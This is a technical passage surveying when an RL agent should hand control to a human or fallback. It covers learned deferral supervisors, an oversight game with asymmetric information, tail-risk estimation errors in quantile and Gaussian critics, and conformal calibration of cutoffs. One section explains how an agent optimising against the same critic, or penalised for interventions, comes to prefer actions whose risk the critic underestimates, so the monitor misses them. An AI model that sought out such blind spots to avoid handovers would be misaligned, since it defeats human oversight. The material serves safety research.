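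The delegation results come from a simulation in which a learned supervisor chooses how carefully to check the work while a human is in charge, and how urgently to switch control in either direction. Yan and colleagues assume that the supervisor sees incidents promptly, that checking makes each incident less likely to lead to another, and that an incident's severity does not depend on how many came before. The AI's policy stays fixed. Starting under AI control, the learned supervisor had a net cost of 93.6, compared with 98.1 for permanent AI control. Starting under human control, it had a net cost of 94.7, compared with 96.0 for permanent human control. Without the filters that track when incidents happened, the net cost when starting under human control rose to 97.2, which is worse than permanent human control.

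The share of time the human was in control depended heavily on how strongly incidents triggered one another. When the AI started in control, the human's share was 0.9% with this effect at half its baseline strength, 46.4% at baseline and 73.6% at one and a half times baseline. Raising the human's fixed cost from 0.75 to 1.25 times its baseline cut the human's share from 76.0% to 13.7%. A higher switching fee kept control where it started, so it reduced the human's share when the AI started in control and increased it when the human did.

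These percentages come from a simulator and don't predict how a real system would behave, but they show that deferral can go from almost never to most of the time over a plausible range of one parameter. The model is also not designed for emergencies. The supervisor sets the rate of switching but not its exact timing, so a takeover comes after a random delay. Yan and colleagues note that critical incidents may need an immediate override outside the model.

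### Private information on both sides

The break-even rule treats $q$ as a property of the fallback. With a human fallback, $q$ also depends on what the human learns from the handover. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) studies a case where the machine knows whether its proposed action is harmful and the human knows how much each outcome matters, but neither knows what the other knows. The machine can act or ask, and if it asks, the human can trust it or step in.

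In Tong's example, a warehouse robot is about to pull an item from a high shelf, and its sensors show that a bracket has partly collapsed. The pull would bring the operator an average loss of 840, compared with a gain of 430 if the bracket were sound. The operator cannot see the bracket and believes there is a 30% chance of a hazard. On that belief the pull has an expected gain of 49, so the operator would approve it if asked. Asking would reduce the payoff by 100 without changing the decision, so the robot pulls the item without asking and the stack falls.

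If both sides understood a request as a sign of danger, the operator would stop the pull. Asking is then worthwhile when

$$b > \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{H - c_{\text{ov}}},$$

where $b$ is the robot's probability that the operator is someone who would want to prevent this harm, $H$ is the harm, $c_{\text{ask}}$ is the cost of asking and $c_{\text{ov}}$ is the cost of stepping in. The threshold here is $100/840$, about 0.12, and the robot's probability is 0.5. The prior chance of a hazard does not appear in the formula, because the robot already knows about the hazard and the request passes that knowledge on. Without this shared understanding, the operator steps in only if their own prior exceeds 0.34. Tong calls the region between the two rules a "slab" of avoidable harm.

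In the break-even calculation, an operator who takes over without learning why has a $q$ close to the robot's $p$, so the handover has no benefit. If the alarm comes with a credible reason, $q$ drops to almost zero. The same operator can therefore warrant very different bounds depending on how the handover works.

An operator who doesn't trust the robot can come to trust it over repeated rounds. The operator may learn from accidents that the robot's pulls are dangerous, and Tong derives limits on the average number of rounds this takes when single outcomes are ambiguous. Alternatively, the robot can keep asking whenever it sees a hazard, even though the operator ignores the first request. The operator updates their belief by the next round, and this policy does better than never asking if $b$ exceeds the earlier threshold divided by the discount factor.

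These results hold under narrow conditions. The robot and operator share the same goal, so the robot never stays silent to pursue a different one. The exact thresholds cover two types of robot knowledge and two types of operator, and the operator can only accept the action or stop it. Actions have no physical effects that carry over from one round to the next. Most tasks that reinforcement learners control do have such effects, and Tong names extending the results to them as the main open problem.

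## Theory: how errors in estimated tails make the rule misfire

The break-even rule assumes that the risks $p$ and $q$ are known, but a working handover rule has only estimates of them. An overestimate can cause a false handover, and an underestimate can cause a missed one. Tail risk is hard to estimate because it depends on rare outcomes.

### How few outcomes a tail estimate rests on

Suppose a tester repeats the same action from the same state $n$ times and records each cost. The share of trials with a violation estimates the violation probability $p$, with a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. When $p$ is small, the standard error divided by $p$ is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of violations. A relative standard error of 10% therefore requires about 100 violations, or about 100,000 independent trials when $p$ is 0.001. Putting an upper bound on $p$ takes fewer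 trials than estimating it this precisely. If 3,000 trials produce no violation, the tester can be 95% confident that $p$ is below 0.001.

The usual estimate of CVaR averages the worst $\alpha n$ costs, so at the 5% level only 50 of 1,000 trials count towards the average. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2019) writes this estimate as the true VaR plus the averaged excesses over it, plus a small remainder. Its standard error is then approximately

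$$\mathrm{SE} \approx \sqrt{\frac{s^2 + (1-\alpha)\,(\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha - \mathrm{VaR}_\alpha)^2}{\alpha n}},$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the costs within the worst $\alpha$ share. For action A, which costs 100 with probability 0.02 and otherwise nothing, the standard error at the 5% level is $280/\sqrt{n}$. That is 28 with 100 trials and 8.9 with 1,000, for a true CVaR of 40.

Heavy tails make this worse. With 1,000 trials, the relative standard error of CVaR at 5% is about 5% for a cost whose chance of exceeding $x$ falls exponentially, and about 14% for one whose chance falls as $x^{-2.5}$. If the chance falls as $x^{-2}$ or more slowly, $s$ is infinite and the formula no longer applies, although CVaR may still be finite. The error bars also become less reliable. In simulations in *Statistics of Robust Optimization* (2016), confidence sets for CVaR approached their nominal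 95% coverage more slowly when the data had heavy tails.

Reinforcement learners rarely get repeated trials of this kind. In a continuous state space, an agent almost never visits the same state twice, so its critic must pool evidence from similar states. The effective $n$ for any one action is then unknown, and the critic adds errors of its own.

### Errors that a quantile critic adds

Even a perfectly trained critic can have too few quantiles in the tail to measure a rare disaster. With 32 evenly spaced quantiles, only two lie in the worst 5%, and the estimated CVaR of action A is 62.5 instead of 40.

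Estimates of tail values are also the noisiest. *Extreme Risk Mitigation in Reinforcement Learning using Extreme Value Theory* (Somavaji NS, Wang and colleagues, 2023) gives the variance of an estimated quantile at level $\tau$ as $\tau(1-\tau)/(n f^2)$, where $f$ is the probability density of the cost at that quantile. Since $f$ is small in the tail, the variance is large. With exponentially distributed costs, the estimated 99th percentile has 99 times the variance of the estimated median. The paper also cites work on under-coverage, in which outcomes exceed an estimated high quantile more often than they should. This error leads to missed handovers.

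Adding more quantiles describes the tail in finer detail but supplies no new observations of it. *EX-DRL* (Malekzadeh, Poulos and colleagues, 2024) warns that each added quantile is another parameter to fit, which raises the risk of overfitting and the amount of computation needed.

The learning rule itself responds weakly to rare, large costs. *The Statistical Benefits of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning for Value Estimation* (Rowland, Tang and colleagues, 2023) analyses the version that stores its estimates in a table. Each update moves a quantile up or down according to whether the target was above or below it, regardless of how far away the target was. This makes estimates of a mean less sensitive to outliers, but a handover rule needs the critic to learn from those outliers. With a constant learning rate of 0.1, the highest of 32 quantiles for action A takes about 230,000 visits,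 including some 4,600 disasters, to climb from 0 to 100. A higher learning rate shortens the climb but makes the estimates fluctuate more once they get there. Neural critics use a smoothed loss and adaptive step sizes, so their speed differs.

Rowland and colleagues split the total error into a finite-sample error, which shrinks as data accumulate, and a fixed-point error, which would remain even with unlimited data. The fixed-point error arises because the critic keeps only $m$ numbers per action and discards the rest of the distribution at every update. These losses accumulate because the critic bootstraps, meaning that it learns from its own simplified predictions for the next state.

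Bootstrapping can reduce the estimate of a large risk to zero. Suppose each of 100 steps has a 1% chance of a disaster that costs 100 and ends the episode. The chance of disaster over the whole episode is 63%. The highest of the 32 quantiles is at 98.4%, and 99% of outcomes at the last step cost nothing, so all the quantiles there are zero. One step earlier, the target combines a 1% chance of a cost of 100 with the zeros from the last step, so the quantiles are zero again. The same happens at every earlier step, so the estimated CVaR at the start is zero. A safety critic that learned the violation probability directly would converge to 63% at the start.

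The error can also go the other way. In an example in *An Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning* (2023), one quantile always settles at the highest possible return, 20, however many quantiles the critic has. A similar example with costs is a process that never ends and incurs a cost of 1 with probability 0.6 at each step, with a discount factor of 0.95. The mean total is 12 and the true CVaR at 5% is about 15. The worst possible total is 20, which requires a cost at every step forever.

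The highest of $m$ quantiles leaves a probability of $0.5/m$ above it. In the target, a cost now followed by the highest predicted total has a larger probability, $0.6/m$. The highest quantile must therefore equal 1 plus 0.95 times itself, so it is 20. By similar reasoning, the next quantile is at least 19. The estimated CVaR is at least 19.6 with 32 quantiles and at least 18.1 with 100. A cutoff of 17 would cause a false handover at every step, and no amount of further training would stop it.

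Rowland and colleagues limit the fixed-point error of the mean to

$$\frac{R_{\max}-R_{\min}}{2m(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $R_{\max}$ and $R_{\min}$ are the largest and smallest possible one-step rewards. With rewards between 0 and 1, $m=32$ and $\gamma=0.9$, the limit is 1.6 on a scale from 0 to 10. With $\gamma=0.99$ it is 156 on a scale from 0 to 100, so it guarantees nothing. Typical errors may be far smaller. In their tests on nine small problems, a critic with 128 quantiles often estimated the mean better than ordinary temporal-difference learning when the environment was random. Those tests measured the mean, however, and the fixed-point errors in the two examples above are concentrated in the tail.

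### Confidence intervals for quantile critics

A designer might want a confidence interval around each estimated risk. Cheng, Peng and Zhang (2026), in *Statistical Efficiency and Inference of Quantile Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, show how to construct intervals for quantities computed from a quantile critic's fixed point. They assume finitely many states and actions, and a simulator that draws $n$ independent samples of the reward and next state for every state-action pair. The largest error in any quantile, measured against the fixed point, is then at most roughly proportional to $\sqrt{m/n}$. Cheng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Finite-Sample Analysis of Quantile Temporal-Difference Learning*, prove a similar rate, $\sqrt{m/T}$, for a critic that updates its table over $T$ rounds.

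In Cheng, Peng and Zhang's simulations of a two-state problem, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 83% to 86% of runs with 10 samples per pair, and in 93% to 95% with 100. Their theoretical bound on the error of the normal approximation is much weaker. It scales as $m^{13/4}n^{-1/4}$ for $m$ quantiles and $n$ samples, so with 32 quantiles, and ignoring constants, the bound is informative only with more than $10^{19}$ samples.

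The "right value" in those tests is the fixed point's, which may differ from the true distribution's, so the interval can shrink around a wrong number as $n$ grows. A separate theorem limits the gap between the fixed point and the true distribution to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest change in the true quantile function between levels $1/(2m)$ apart. That change shrinks as $m$ grows if the distribution is smooth, but it stays at 100 for any $m$ if the action is like A, whose costs jump from 0 to 100 at the 98th percentile. The assumption of continuous, positive reward densities excludes such jumps, but a crash that costs far more than any ordinary event produces one.

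### A Gaussian critic and a rare disaster

An older shortcut avoids quantiles altogether. Yang, Simão and colleagues (2021), in *WCSAC*, introduced Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic, which trains one network to predict the mean $Q$ of the cost-to-go and another to predict its variance $V$. It treats the cost-to-go as Gaussian, so that

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha = Q + \frac{\varphi(\Phi^{-1}(\alpha))}{\alpha}\sqrt{V},$$

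where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the density and the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. During training, a penalty on the policy grows when this CVaR exceeds a limit.

Action A has a mean cost of 2 and a standard deviation of 14. At the 5% level the multiplier is 2.06, so the formula gives $2 + 2.06 \times 14$, or about 31. The table compares this with other tail levels and with two more actions with the same mean cost. In every row, the critic has learned the mean and variance exactly.

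| Action | Tail level | Gaussian CVaR | True CVaR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: 100 with probability 0.02, otherwise 0 | 10% | 27 | 20 |
| A | 5% | 31 | 40 |
| A | 2% | 36 | 100 |
| 1,000 with probability 0.002, otherwise 0 | 5% | 94 | 40 |
| 4, with a 2% chance of a windfall of 96 instead | 5% | 31 | 4 |

The formula can underestimate or overestimate tail risk. A designer who moves from the 5% to the 2% level to be more careful about disasters makes the underestimate worse. With a cutoff of 50 at the 2% level, the agent keeps control of action A, whose true CVaR is twice the cutoff. The formula also gives the windfall action the same score as A, as a variance threshold does.

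Replacing the Gaussian multiplier with $\sqrt{(1-\alpha)/\alpha}$ gives the highest CVaR that any distribution with the same mean and variance can have. For action A this is 63 at the 5% level and 100 at the 2% level, so with a correct mean and variance the rule would never underestimate the risk. But it also gives 63 for the windfall action, so the rule would cause many more false handovers.

Later work moved to more flexible critics. In *RACER*, Stachowicz and Levine (2024) criticise the Gaussian form because it cannot represent a rare failure as a separate outcome. In their simulated off-road driving tests, Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic trained unstably and rolled over 445 times on bumpy ground, compared with 363 times for a standard agent that ignored risk. The methods differ in several design choices, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of the Gaussian assumption. A 2023 successor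 to Worst-Case Soft Actor-Critic uses quantile critics.

### From estimation errors to misfires

How much these errors matter depends on how often the agent proposes something dangerous. Suppose the true risk exceeds the bound in 1% of states, and the rule fires in 90% of those states and 5% of the others. The deferral rate is then $0.01 \times 0.90 + 0.99 \times 0.05$, or 5.9%, and only 15% of the handovers are warranted. For half of them to be warranted, the false-alarm rate would have to drop from 5% to 0.9%.

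These detection and false-alarm rates depend on how accurately the rule estimates CVaR. Suppose the bound on CVaR at the 5% level is 20. In 1% of cases, an agent proposes action A, which has a CVaR of 40. In the rest, it proposes a milder gamble that loses 100 with probability 0.005 and has a CVaR of 10. The table shows how the rule performs when it estimates each CVaR from repeated trials.

| Trials per action | Cutoff | A triggers a handover | Milder gamble triggers a handover | Deferral rate | Warranted share |
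| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 20 | 60% | 9% | 9.5% | 6% |
| 100 | 10 | 87% | 39% | 40% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 99% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 43% |

With 100 trials, each disaster adds 20 to the estimate, so the estimate exceeds a cutoff of 20 only if there are at least two disasters. Action A produces fewer than two in 40% of samples, and in those samples the rule fails to defer. Lowering the cutoff to 10 catches more of these cases but raises the deferral rate to 40%. Collecting ten times as much data reduces both missed and unnecessary deferrals.

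False alarms also add up over an episode. If each step independently has a 1% chance of a false alarm, a 200-step episode has an 87% chance of at least one. Keeping that chance to 10% would require a false-alarm rate of about 0.05% per step.

A critic's errors are seldom independent from one step to the next, because the network represents neighbouring states similarly. If false alarms come in runs of 20 steps, a 1% rate per step produces at least one alarm in only about 10% of 200-step episodes, but each run takes control away for much longer than a single-step alarm would. This dependence is dangerous when the errors are missed handovers. Suppose a hazard lasts five steps and the rule has a 90% chance of detecting it at each step. The rule would miss the hazard entirely one time in 100,000 if its errors were independent, but one time in ten if the same error persisted through all five steps.

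### Selection makes both errors worse

Even if a critic's errors average zero over all proposals, its highest estimates can be disproportionately overestimates, because ordinary proposals with a large upward error outnumber the truly dangerous ones. Suppose the true CVaRs of an agent's proposals are normally distributed with a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 3, and the critic's errors have a standard deviation of 4. Among proposals with an estimate of 25, the true CVaR averages 15.4, and only about 3% exceed a bound of 20.

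An agent that looks for low estimates creates the opposite problem. Suppose it can choose among ten actions, each with a true CVaR of 25, and the estimation errors are independent, each with a standard deviation of 4. Any single estimate has an 11% chance of being 20 or below. If the agent proposes the action with the lowest estimate, that chance rises to 67%. The missed-handover rate is then six times as high, even though the critic is as accurate as before.

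This kind of search happens during training whenever the policy learns from the same critic that the handover rule uses. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026) explain in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration* that an objective that favours high estimated return and low estimated cost also favours overestimates of return and underestimates of cost. They describe the resulting bias as a common cause of unsafe policies in off-policy learning, where an agent reuses data collected by earlier versions of its policy. Bootstrapping then passes the bias back to earlier states, so an underestimate of 0.1 at each update can build up to about 10 when $\gamma = 0.99$.

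A penalty for interventions gives the agent a further incentive to find actions whose risk the critic underestimates. A separate critic for the handover rule would help if the policy never trains against it and its errors are independent of the first critic's. It would help much less in states where both critics lack data.

### Extreme-value models of the tail

One family of remedies gets more out of the available data by assuming a shape for the tail. Extreme value theory shows that, for a wide class of distributions, the amounts by which outcomes exceed a high threshold $u$ approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. This distribution has a scale $\sigma$ and a shape $\xi$, and a larger $\xi$ means a heavier tail. The tester fits both parameters to all costs above $u$ and then calculates the CVaR further out:

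$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha \approx u + \frac{\sigma}{1-\xi}\left[1 + \frac{r^{\xi}-1}{\xi}\right], \qquad r = \frac{\Pr(Z>u)}{\alpha}.$$

The formula requires $\xi < 1$ and a VaR above the threshold $u$. Suppose 100 of 1,000 costs exceed $u = 10$, the fitted scale is 5 and the fitted shape is 0.4. CVaR at the 0.1% level is then about 129. A direct estimate at that level would rest on only one of the 1,000 costs.

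That number is very sensitive to $\xi$. With the scale held fixed, a shape of 0.3 gives 88 and a shape of 0.5 gives 200. The standard error of $\xi$ from 100 exceedances is about 0.14, so both shapes are well within the uncertainty. The number also depends on the choice of threshold. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026), in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*, note that a low threshold gives more data but may include outcomes that the Pareto form does not fit, while a high one leaves few observations.

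*Risk-Averse Action Selection Using Extreme Value Theory Estimates of the CVaR* (2019) derives a confidence interval by assuming that the Pareto form is exact. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (2021) corrects for part of the misfit and reports good interval coverage at reasonable sample sizes. Its estimator's advantage over the sample average was largest when tails were heavy.

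Somavaji NS and colleagues build the same idea into a critic. Their critic uses quantiles for the body of the distribution and, above a chosen level, a Pareto tail whose parameters depend on the state and action. They fit the tail to samples from the critic's own predicted distribution, so it can smooth and extend what the critic has learned but cannot recover a disaster missing from those predictions. Malekzadeh and colleagues use a similar combination to hedge financial options and report more accurate estimates of VaR and CVaR than with quantiles alone.

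Pérez Mendoza and Godin extend the approach to training neural policies. They trained two hedging policies to minimise CVaR at the 0.1% level, identical except that one used the ordinary estimate and the other used the extreme-value estimate. On 100,000 ordinary test paths, the two performed almost identically, both with a mean hedging error of −1.31. On 3,000 paths from the most extreme 0.1% of market outcomes, the mean error was 10.0 for the extreme-value policy and 17.5 for the other. The advantage persisted when they cut the training data from 400,000 paths to 50,000. They caution that overall risk did not necessarily fall by as much as the error on the extreme paths. That test also compares trained policies, so it does not measure how accurate the risk estimate for a single action would be.

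The central assumption of a handover rule is that moderately bad outcomes are informative about catastrophic ones. This is plausible for market losses, where a large fall resembles a small one on a bigger scale. It is less plausible for a car, where the moderately bad outcomes are hard braking and the catastrophic ones are collisions. Data on hard braking, however plentiful, may reveal little about the severity or frequency of crashes.

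### Ensembles and cautious cost estimates

A critic may also miss a risk because it has seen too little data. This part of the error is epistemic, and the usual remedy is an ensemble. RACER trains several distributional critics, pools their predictions into one distribution, and uses its CVaR. In the earlier example of ten networks, pooling let a single outlying network trigger a handover. Stachowicz and Levine prove that the pooled CVaR is always at least as pessimistic as the average of the members' CVaRs.

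They show a case like this from a simulated drive. Moments before the car rolled over, only one member of the ensemble predicted the failure. The mean of the pooled return distribution stayed fairly high, but its CVaR fell sharply.

RACER trains the policy to avoid bad tails and gradually raises the car's speed limit as the critics' uncertainty falls. In five simulated training runs on flat ground, it averaged 69 rollovers, compared with 122 without its treatment of epistemic uncertainty and 287 for a standard agent. On bumpy ground the figures were 100, 165 and 363. These results show that the estimates were useful for training, but RACER has no handover rule, so they don't provide false-alarm or detection rates. The method also needs a set of cautious actions that are safe from the start, such as driving slowly.

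Ensembles cannot reveal a mistake that all their members share. In an audit of trained critics, Prasad found that ensembling reduced the number of false risk claims, but many remained.

Another remedy is to bias the cost estimate upwards. Li and colleagues pool the quantiles from all their cost critics, sort them, and drop the lowest few before computing the training target. This counteracts the policy's tendency to choose actions whose costs are underestimated. The correction compounds with each update, as the bias does. If each update drops the lowest tenth of the values, a disaster's weight grows by a factor of about 1.11 each time, so a 2% risk ten steps ahead can count as 5.7%. The designer has to choose how many values to drop, and dropping too many will cause false handovers in safe states that precede a small risk.

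Li and colleagues also measure how much the critics' estimates of each quantile differ. They subtract a multiple of this spread from the cost estimates when the agent explores, so that it tries actions that might have low costs. A handover rule would need to add the spread instead, so that a wider spread in the tail estimates makes a handover more likely. Conformal methods leave the critic unchanged and use separate data to correct the cutoff.

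### What it costs to certify a chance constraint

A designer can require proof that the violation probability is within its limit instead of correcting a point estimate. *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates* (Lu and Yi, 2026) derives how much data this proof takes when the constraint applies to the total discounted cost of a trajectory. The method gives the agent a safety budget and subtracts each step's cost from it. The violation probability is then the chance that the budget runs out, which a recursion can compute one step at a time.

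The true transition probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from samples and builds a confidence set around each estimate. At every step, the recursion uses the worst probabilities in the set. If the sets contain the true probabilities, the resulting upper limit on the violation probability holds for every policy at once. It therefore remains valid even if the algorithm picks a policy after looking at the data, which makes ordinary estimates too optimistic.

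The data requirement has two parts. If there are $K$ combinations of state and action, it grows as

$$\frac{K}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{1}{\rho^2} + \frac{1}{(1-\gamma)^2\varepsilon^2}\right),$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. Here $\varepsilon$ is the acceptable loss of reward and $\rho$ is a safety margin. The result promises a return close to that of the best policy whose violation probability is at least $\rho$ below the limit. Lu and Yi prove that no method can do better in the worst case, apart from the logarithmic factors. Halving the margin quadruples the safety part of the requirement, so policies just inside the limit are the most expensive to certify.

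They propose a second algorithm for policies that choose actions at random. It checks a finished policy on fresh trajectories. With $m$ constraints, a failure probability of $\zeta$ and a margin of $\rho$, the check uses $2\ln(2m/\zeta)/\rho^2$ trajectories per constraint. For one constraint, 95% confidence and a margin of 0.01, that is about 74,000. For a limit of 0.001 and a margin of 0.0005, it is about 30 million. The formula doesn't account for how little the observed frequency of a rare event varies. A binomial test that does could separate a risk of 0.0005 from one of 0.001 with roughly 30,000 trajectories.

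Lu and Yi tested the first algorithm on a simulated power network with a battery, where the violation probability had to stay below 15%, a far looser limit than one for rare catastrophes. The algorithm returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials with 1,500 samples for each state and action, and it picked the best policy in all 60 with 5,000 samples. The theory requires a finite number of states, a fixed limit on how many states can follow each action, and a planner that can solve the constrained problem.

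When the data are insufficient to certify any policy, both algorithms return "UNRESOLVED". A handover rule that treated unresolved actions as dangerous would start with the fallback in control almost everywhere. The agent would gain autonomy only as evidence accumulated, and last in the states where its true risk is closest to the bound.

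## Theory: setting the cutoff from data with a guarantee

A biased critic can still support a good handover rule, as long as dangerous actions tend to get higher estimates than safe ones. Calibration treats the critic's estimate as a score on an arbitrary scale. The designer collects cases known to be dangerous and picks a cutoff that would have caught enough of them. Unlike the certificates of Lu and Yi, this method doesn't require a finite number of states or a model of how the environment moves between them.

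### From a bound on harm to a miss rate

Suppose the agent alone would crash in 2% of episodes, and the designer accepts crashes in 0.8%. When the fallback takes over in a dangerous episode, it fails to prevent the crash a quarter of the time. If $m$ is the miss rate, meaning the share of dangerous episodes in which the rule never fires, the probability of a crash is

$$0.02 \times \big[m + 0.25\,(1-m)\big].$$

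The chance of a crash stays within 0.8% if $m$ is at most 20%. A rule that missed nothing would still leave a 0.5% chance of a crash, so no cutoff can meet a limit of 0.4% with this fallback. The formula leaves out crashes that the fallback causes in episodes the agent would have finished safely.

The designer also has to decide what counts as a dangerous case, because the true risk can't be judged from a single outcome. Action A has a 2% chance of disaster, but it usually ends harmlessly. With a simulator, the designer can repeat an action many times from the same state and label it dangerous if the measured CVaR exceeds the bound. Without a simulator, the labels usually come from actual failures, and the miss rate is the share of failures that happen without a handover. The score for a failed episode is then the highest score the critic gave while the fallback still had time to act.

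### Ranking the dangerous cases

The designer holds out $n$ dangerous cases that the critic did not train on and sorts their scores from lowest to highest. To miss at most a share $\varepsilon$ of future dangerous cases, the designer takes the score at rank

$$j = \lfloor \varepsilon\,(n+1) \rfloor$$

and sets the cutoff just below it, so that the rule fires on that score and on everything higher.

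If the next dangerous case comes from the same distribution as the $n$ held-out ones, its score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ ranks among their scores. It falls below the $j$-th lowest with probability $j/(n+1)$, which is at most $\varepsilon$. The argument holds for any number of cases and any critic, however inaccurate. It requires only that the cases be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling the old and new cases would not change their joint distribution.

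Suppose 19 actions whose true CVaR exceeds a bound of 20 have these estimates: 6, 11, 14, 17, 19, 22, 24, 25, 27, 28, 30, 31, 33, 35, 38, 41, 44, 52 and 60. An uncalibrated cutoff of 20 would miss five of them. For a miss rate of 10%, $j$ is 2 and the cutoff goes just below 11. For 5%, it goes just below 6. For 1%, $j$ is zero, so the only rule with a guarantee is one that fires on every action.

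A target of $\varepsilon$ needs at least $1/\varepsilon - 1$ dangerous cases, which is 99 for 1% and 999 for 0.1%. If an agent fails once in 1,000 episodes, collecting 99 failures takes about 99,000 episodes.

The guarantee also holds only on average over the calibration sets the designer might have drawn. With a particular set, the true rate can exceed the target, and by a lot if the set is small. The table shows this for a target of 10%.

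| Dangerous cases | Cutoff just below | True miss rate exceeded by one calibration set in 20 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 | the lowest score | 28% |
| 19 | the 2nd lowest | 23% |
| 99 | the 10th lowest | 15% |
| 999 | the 100th lowest | 12% |

A designer who wants 95% confidence that the true miss rate is at most 10% needs at least 29 cases, and with exactly 29 has to use the lowest score as the cutoff.

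Feldman, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction*, apply this idea when only a few dangerous cases exist. A person watches a robot's runs and stops a run when it looks unsafe. The system later raises an alarm when the robot's state comes within a set distance of any state at which the person stopped a run. The method calibrates that distance by comparing the stopped states with one another, so it needs no separate held-out set. With 25 stopped runs, the lowest miss rate it can guarantee is 1 in 26, or 3.8%. They report that using the alarm to trigger a backup mode made a quadcopter controller safer in 30 test flights across six navigation tasks.

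### Conformal prediction and risk control

Conformal prediction is based on the ranking argument, but is more often used to correct a prediction than to set a cutoff. For each held-out case, the designer subtracts the predicted cost from the realised cost, sorts these errors from lowest to highest, and takes the one at rank $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$. The designer then adds this error as a margin to each new prediction, and the next cost is at or below the corrected prediction with probability at least $1-\alpha$. With 19 cases and $\alpha = 10\%$, the margin is the 18th lowest error. The margin limits how often costs exceed the corrected prediction but not by how much, so it resembles VaR more than CVaR.

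Conformal risk control limits the average of a loss instead. Let $L_i(k)$ be the loss in held-out episode $i$ with cutoff $k$, and let $B$ be the largest possible loss. The designer picks the highest cutoff for which

$$\frac{1}{n+1}\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n} L_i(k) + B\right) \le \alpha.$$

The extra $B$ accounts for the next episode by assuming it will have the worst possible loss. Suppose the loss is 1 for a crash that no alarm preceded and 0 otherwise. With 499 episodes and a limit of 1%, the cutoff may miss at most four crashes. If a crash can instead produce a loss of 100 and the designer accepts an average loss of 0.1, the $B$ term alone exceeds the limit with fewer than 999 episodes. Severe harms therefore require more data, even when none has occurred.

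The standard method assumes that a more cautious setting never increases the loss. A handover rule can break this assumption, because a lower cutoff also gives control to the fallback in states where the fallback is worse. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to losses that can go up as well as down. The extended method starts at the safest setting and stops before the first one that fails the test. The expected loss is then at most $\alpha$ plus a term that depends on how steeply the loss changes with the setting and how much the chosen setting moves when one calibration case changes. A loss that is 1 for a crash and 0 otherwise jumps at the cutoff, so its steepness has no finite limit and the bound doesn't apply directly.

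All these guarantees are averages over both cases and calibration sets. Suppose nine in ten dangerous cases occur in daylight, where the rule misses 1%, and the rest occur at night, where it misses 91%. The overall miss rate is the promised 10%, but the rule is almost useless at night. Prinster and colleagues describe such a guarantee as natural for deciding whether to deploy a policy across a population, but less informative about a particular action in a particular context. A designer can calibrate day and night separately, but this requires dangerous cases from each. If only two of the 19 cases in the earlier example occurred at night, the lowest miss rate the designer could guarantee for night would be 33%.

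### When the cutoff changes the data

Calibration assumes that future cases resemble the held-out ones. If a handover is final, logs of the agent acting alone satisfy this assumption, because the system behaves as the agent did until the first alarm. But most handover rules later return control to the agent, which then starts from states that the fallback produced. The fallback's failure rate, 25% in the earlier example, also changes with the cutoff, because the cutoff determines where the fallback takes over. Retraining the agent again changes the states that the system reaches.

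When the rule hands control to the human or fallback, nobody sees what the agent's action would have led to, so the logs contain only those agent failures that scored below the cutoff. If the designer recalibrates on these failures alone, each recalibration lowers the cutoff.

A calibrated margin can make a safe system unsafe. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives a one-dimensional example in which the system is safe as long as its position $x$ stays at zero or above. The learned model predicts that a positive control raises $x$ and a negative control lowers it, but the reverse is true. The old controller always applies −0.3, so $x$ rises and every run is safe. In 90% of these two-second runs, the model's largest error is at most 1.34.

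A new controller uses 1.34 as its safety margin. It applies a large positive control, which the model predicts will keep $x$ well above zero, but which actually drives $x$ below zero from almost every starting point. The model's error exceeds 1.34 in almost every run. The calibration was correct for the old controller, but it did not apply to the new controller built from its result.

### Conformal Policy Control

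One response is to correct the old data for the change in behaviour. Prinster and colleagues assume that the designer has a safe policy, data from running it, and a newer policy that performs better but may be unsafe. Nobody knows how the environment will respond to the new policy, but its designer can compute how often it would take each action. The method uses this to build a compromise:

$$\pi^{(\beta)}(a \mid x) \propto \min\big(\pi_{\text{new}}(a \mid x),\ \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}(a \mid x)\big).$$

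A small $\beta$ gives the safe policy and a large one gives the new policy. In between, the cap limits the probability of actions that the safe policy would rarely take.

The method tries values of $\beta$ from smallest to largest. For each value, it weights every calibration case by how much more often the compromise would take that action than the safe policy did, and adds an imaginary case with the largest possible weight and the worst possible loss. It stops when the weighted average loss first exceeds $\alpha$ and uses the previous value of $\beta$.

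Suppose there are two actions, a risky one that breaks a constraint 20% of the time and a safe one that never does. The safe policy takes the risky action 5% of the time and the new policy takes it 60% of the time, so their violation probabilities are 1% and 12%. If the violation probability can be at most 5%, the compromise policy could take the risky action up to 25% of the time. With 100 calibration cases that include five risky actions and one violation, the method lets it take the risky action only 12.8% of the time. With 1,000 cases in the same proportions, this rises to 22.8%, because the imaginary case has less influence in a larger sample.

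The expected loss of the resulting policy is at most $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks as $\beta$ becomes less sensitive to any single calibration case. The theorem requires a safe policy whose true risk is at most $\alpha$, a bounded loss, and policies that give nonzero probability to the same actions. The environment and the mix of contexts must also stay the same. After several rounds of deployment, computing the exact weights is too slow because it requires a sum over every ordering of the data. The implementation instead treats the earlier policies as one mixture and estimates the largest weight from samples, so the theorem does not strictly cover it.

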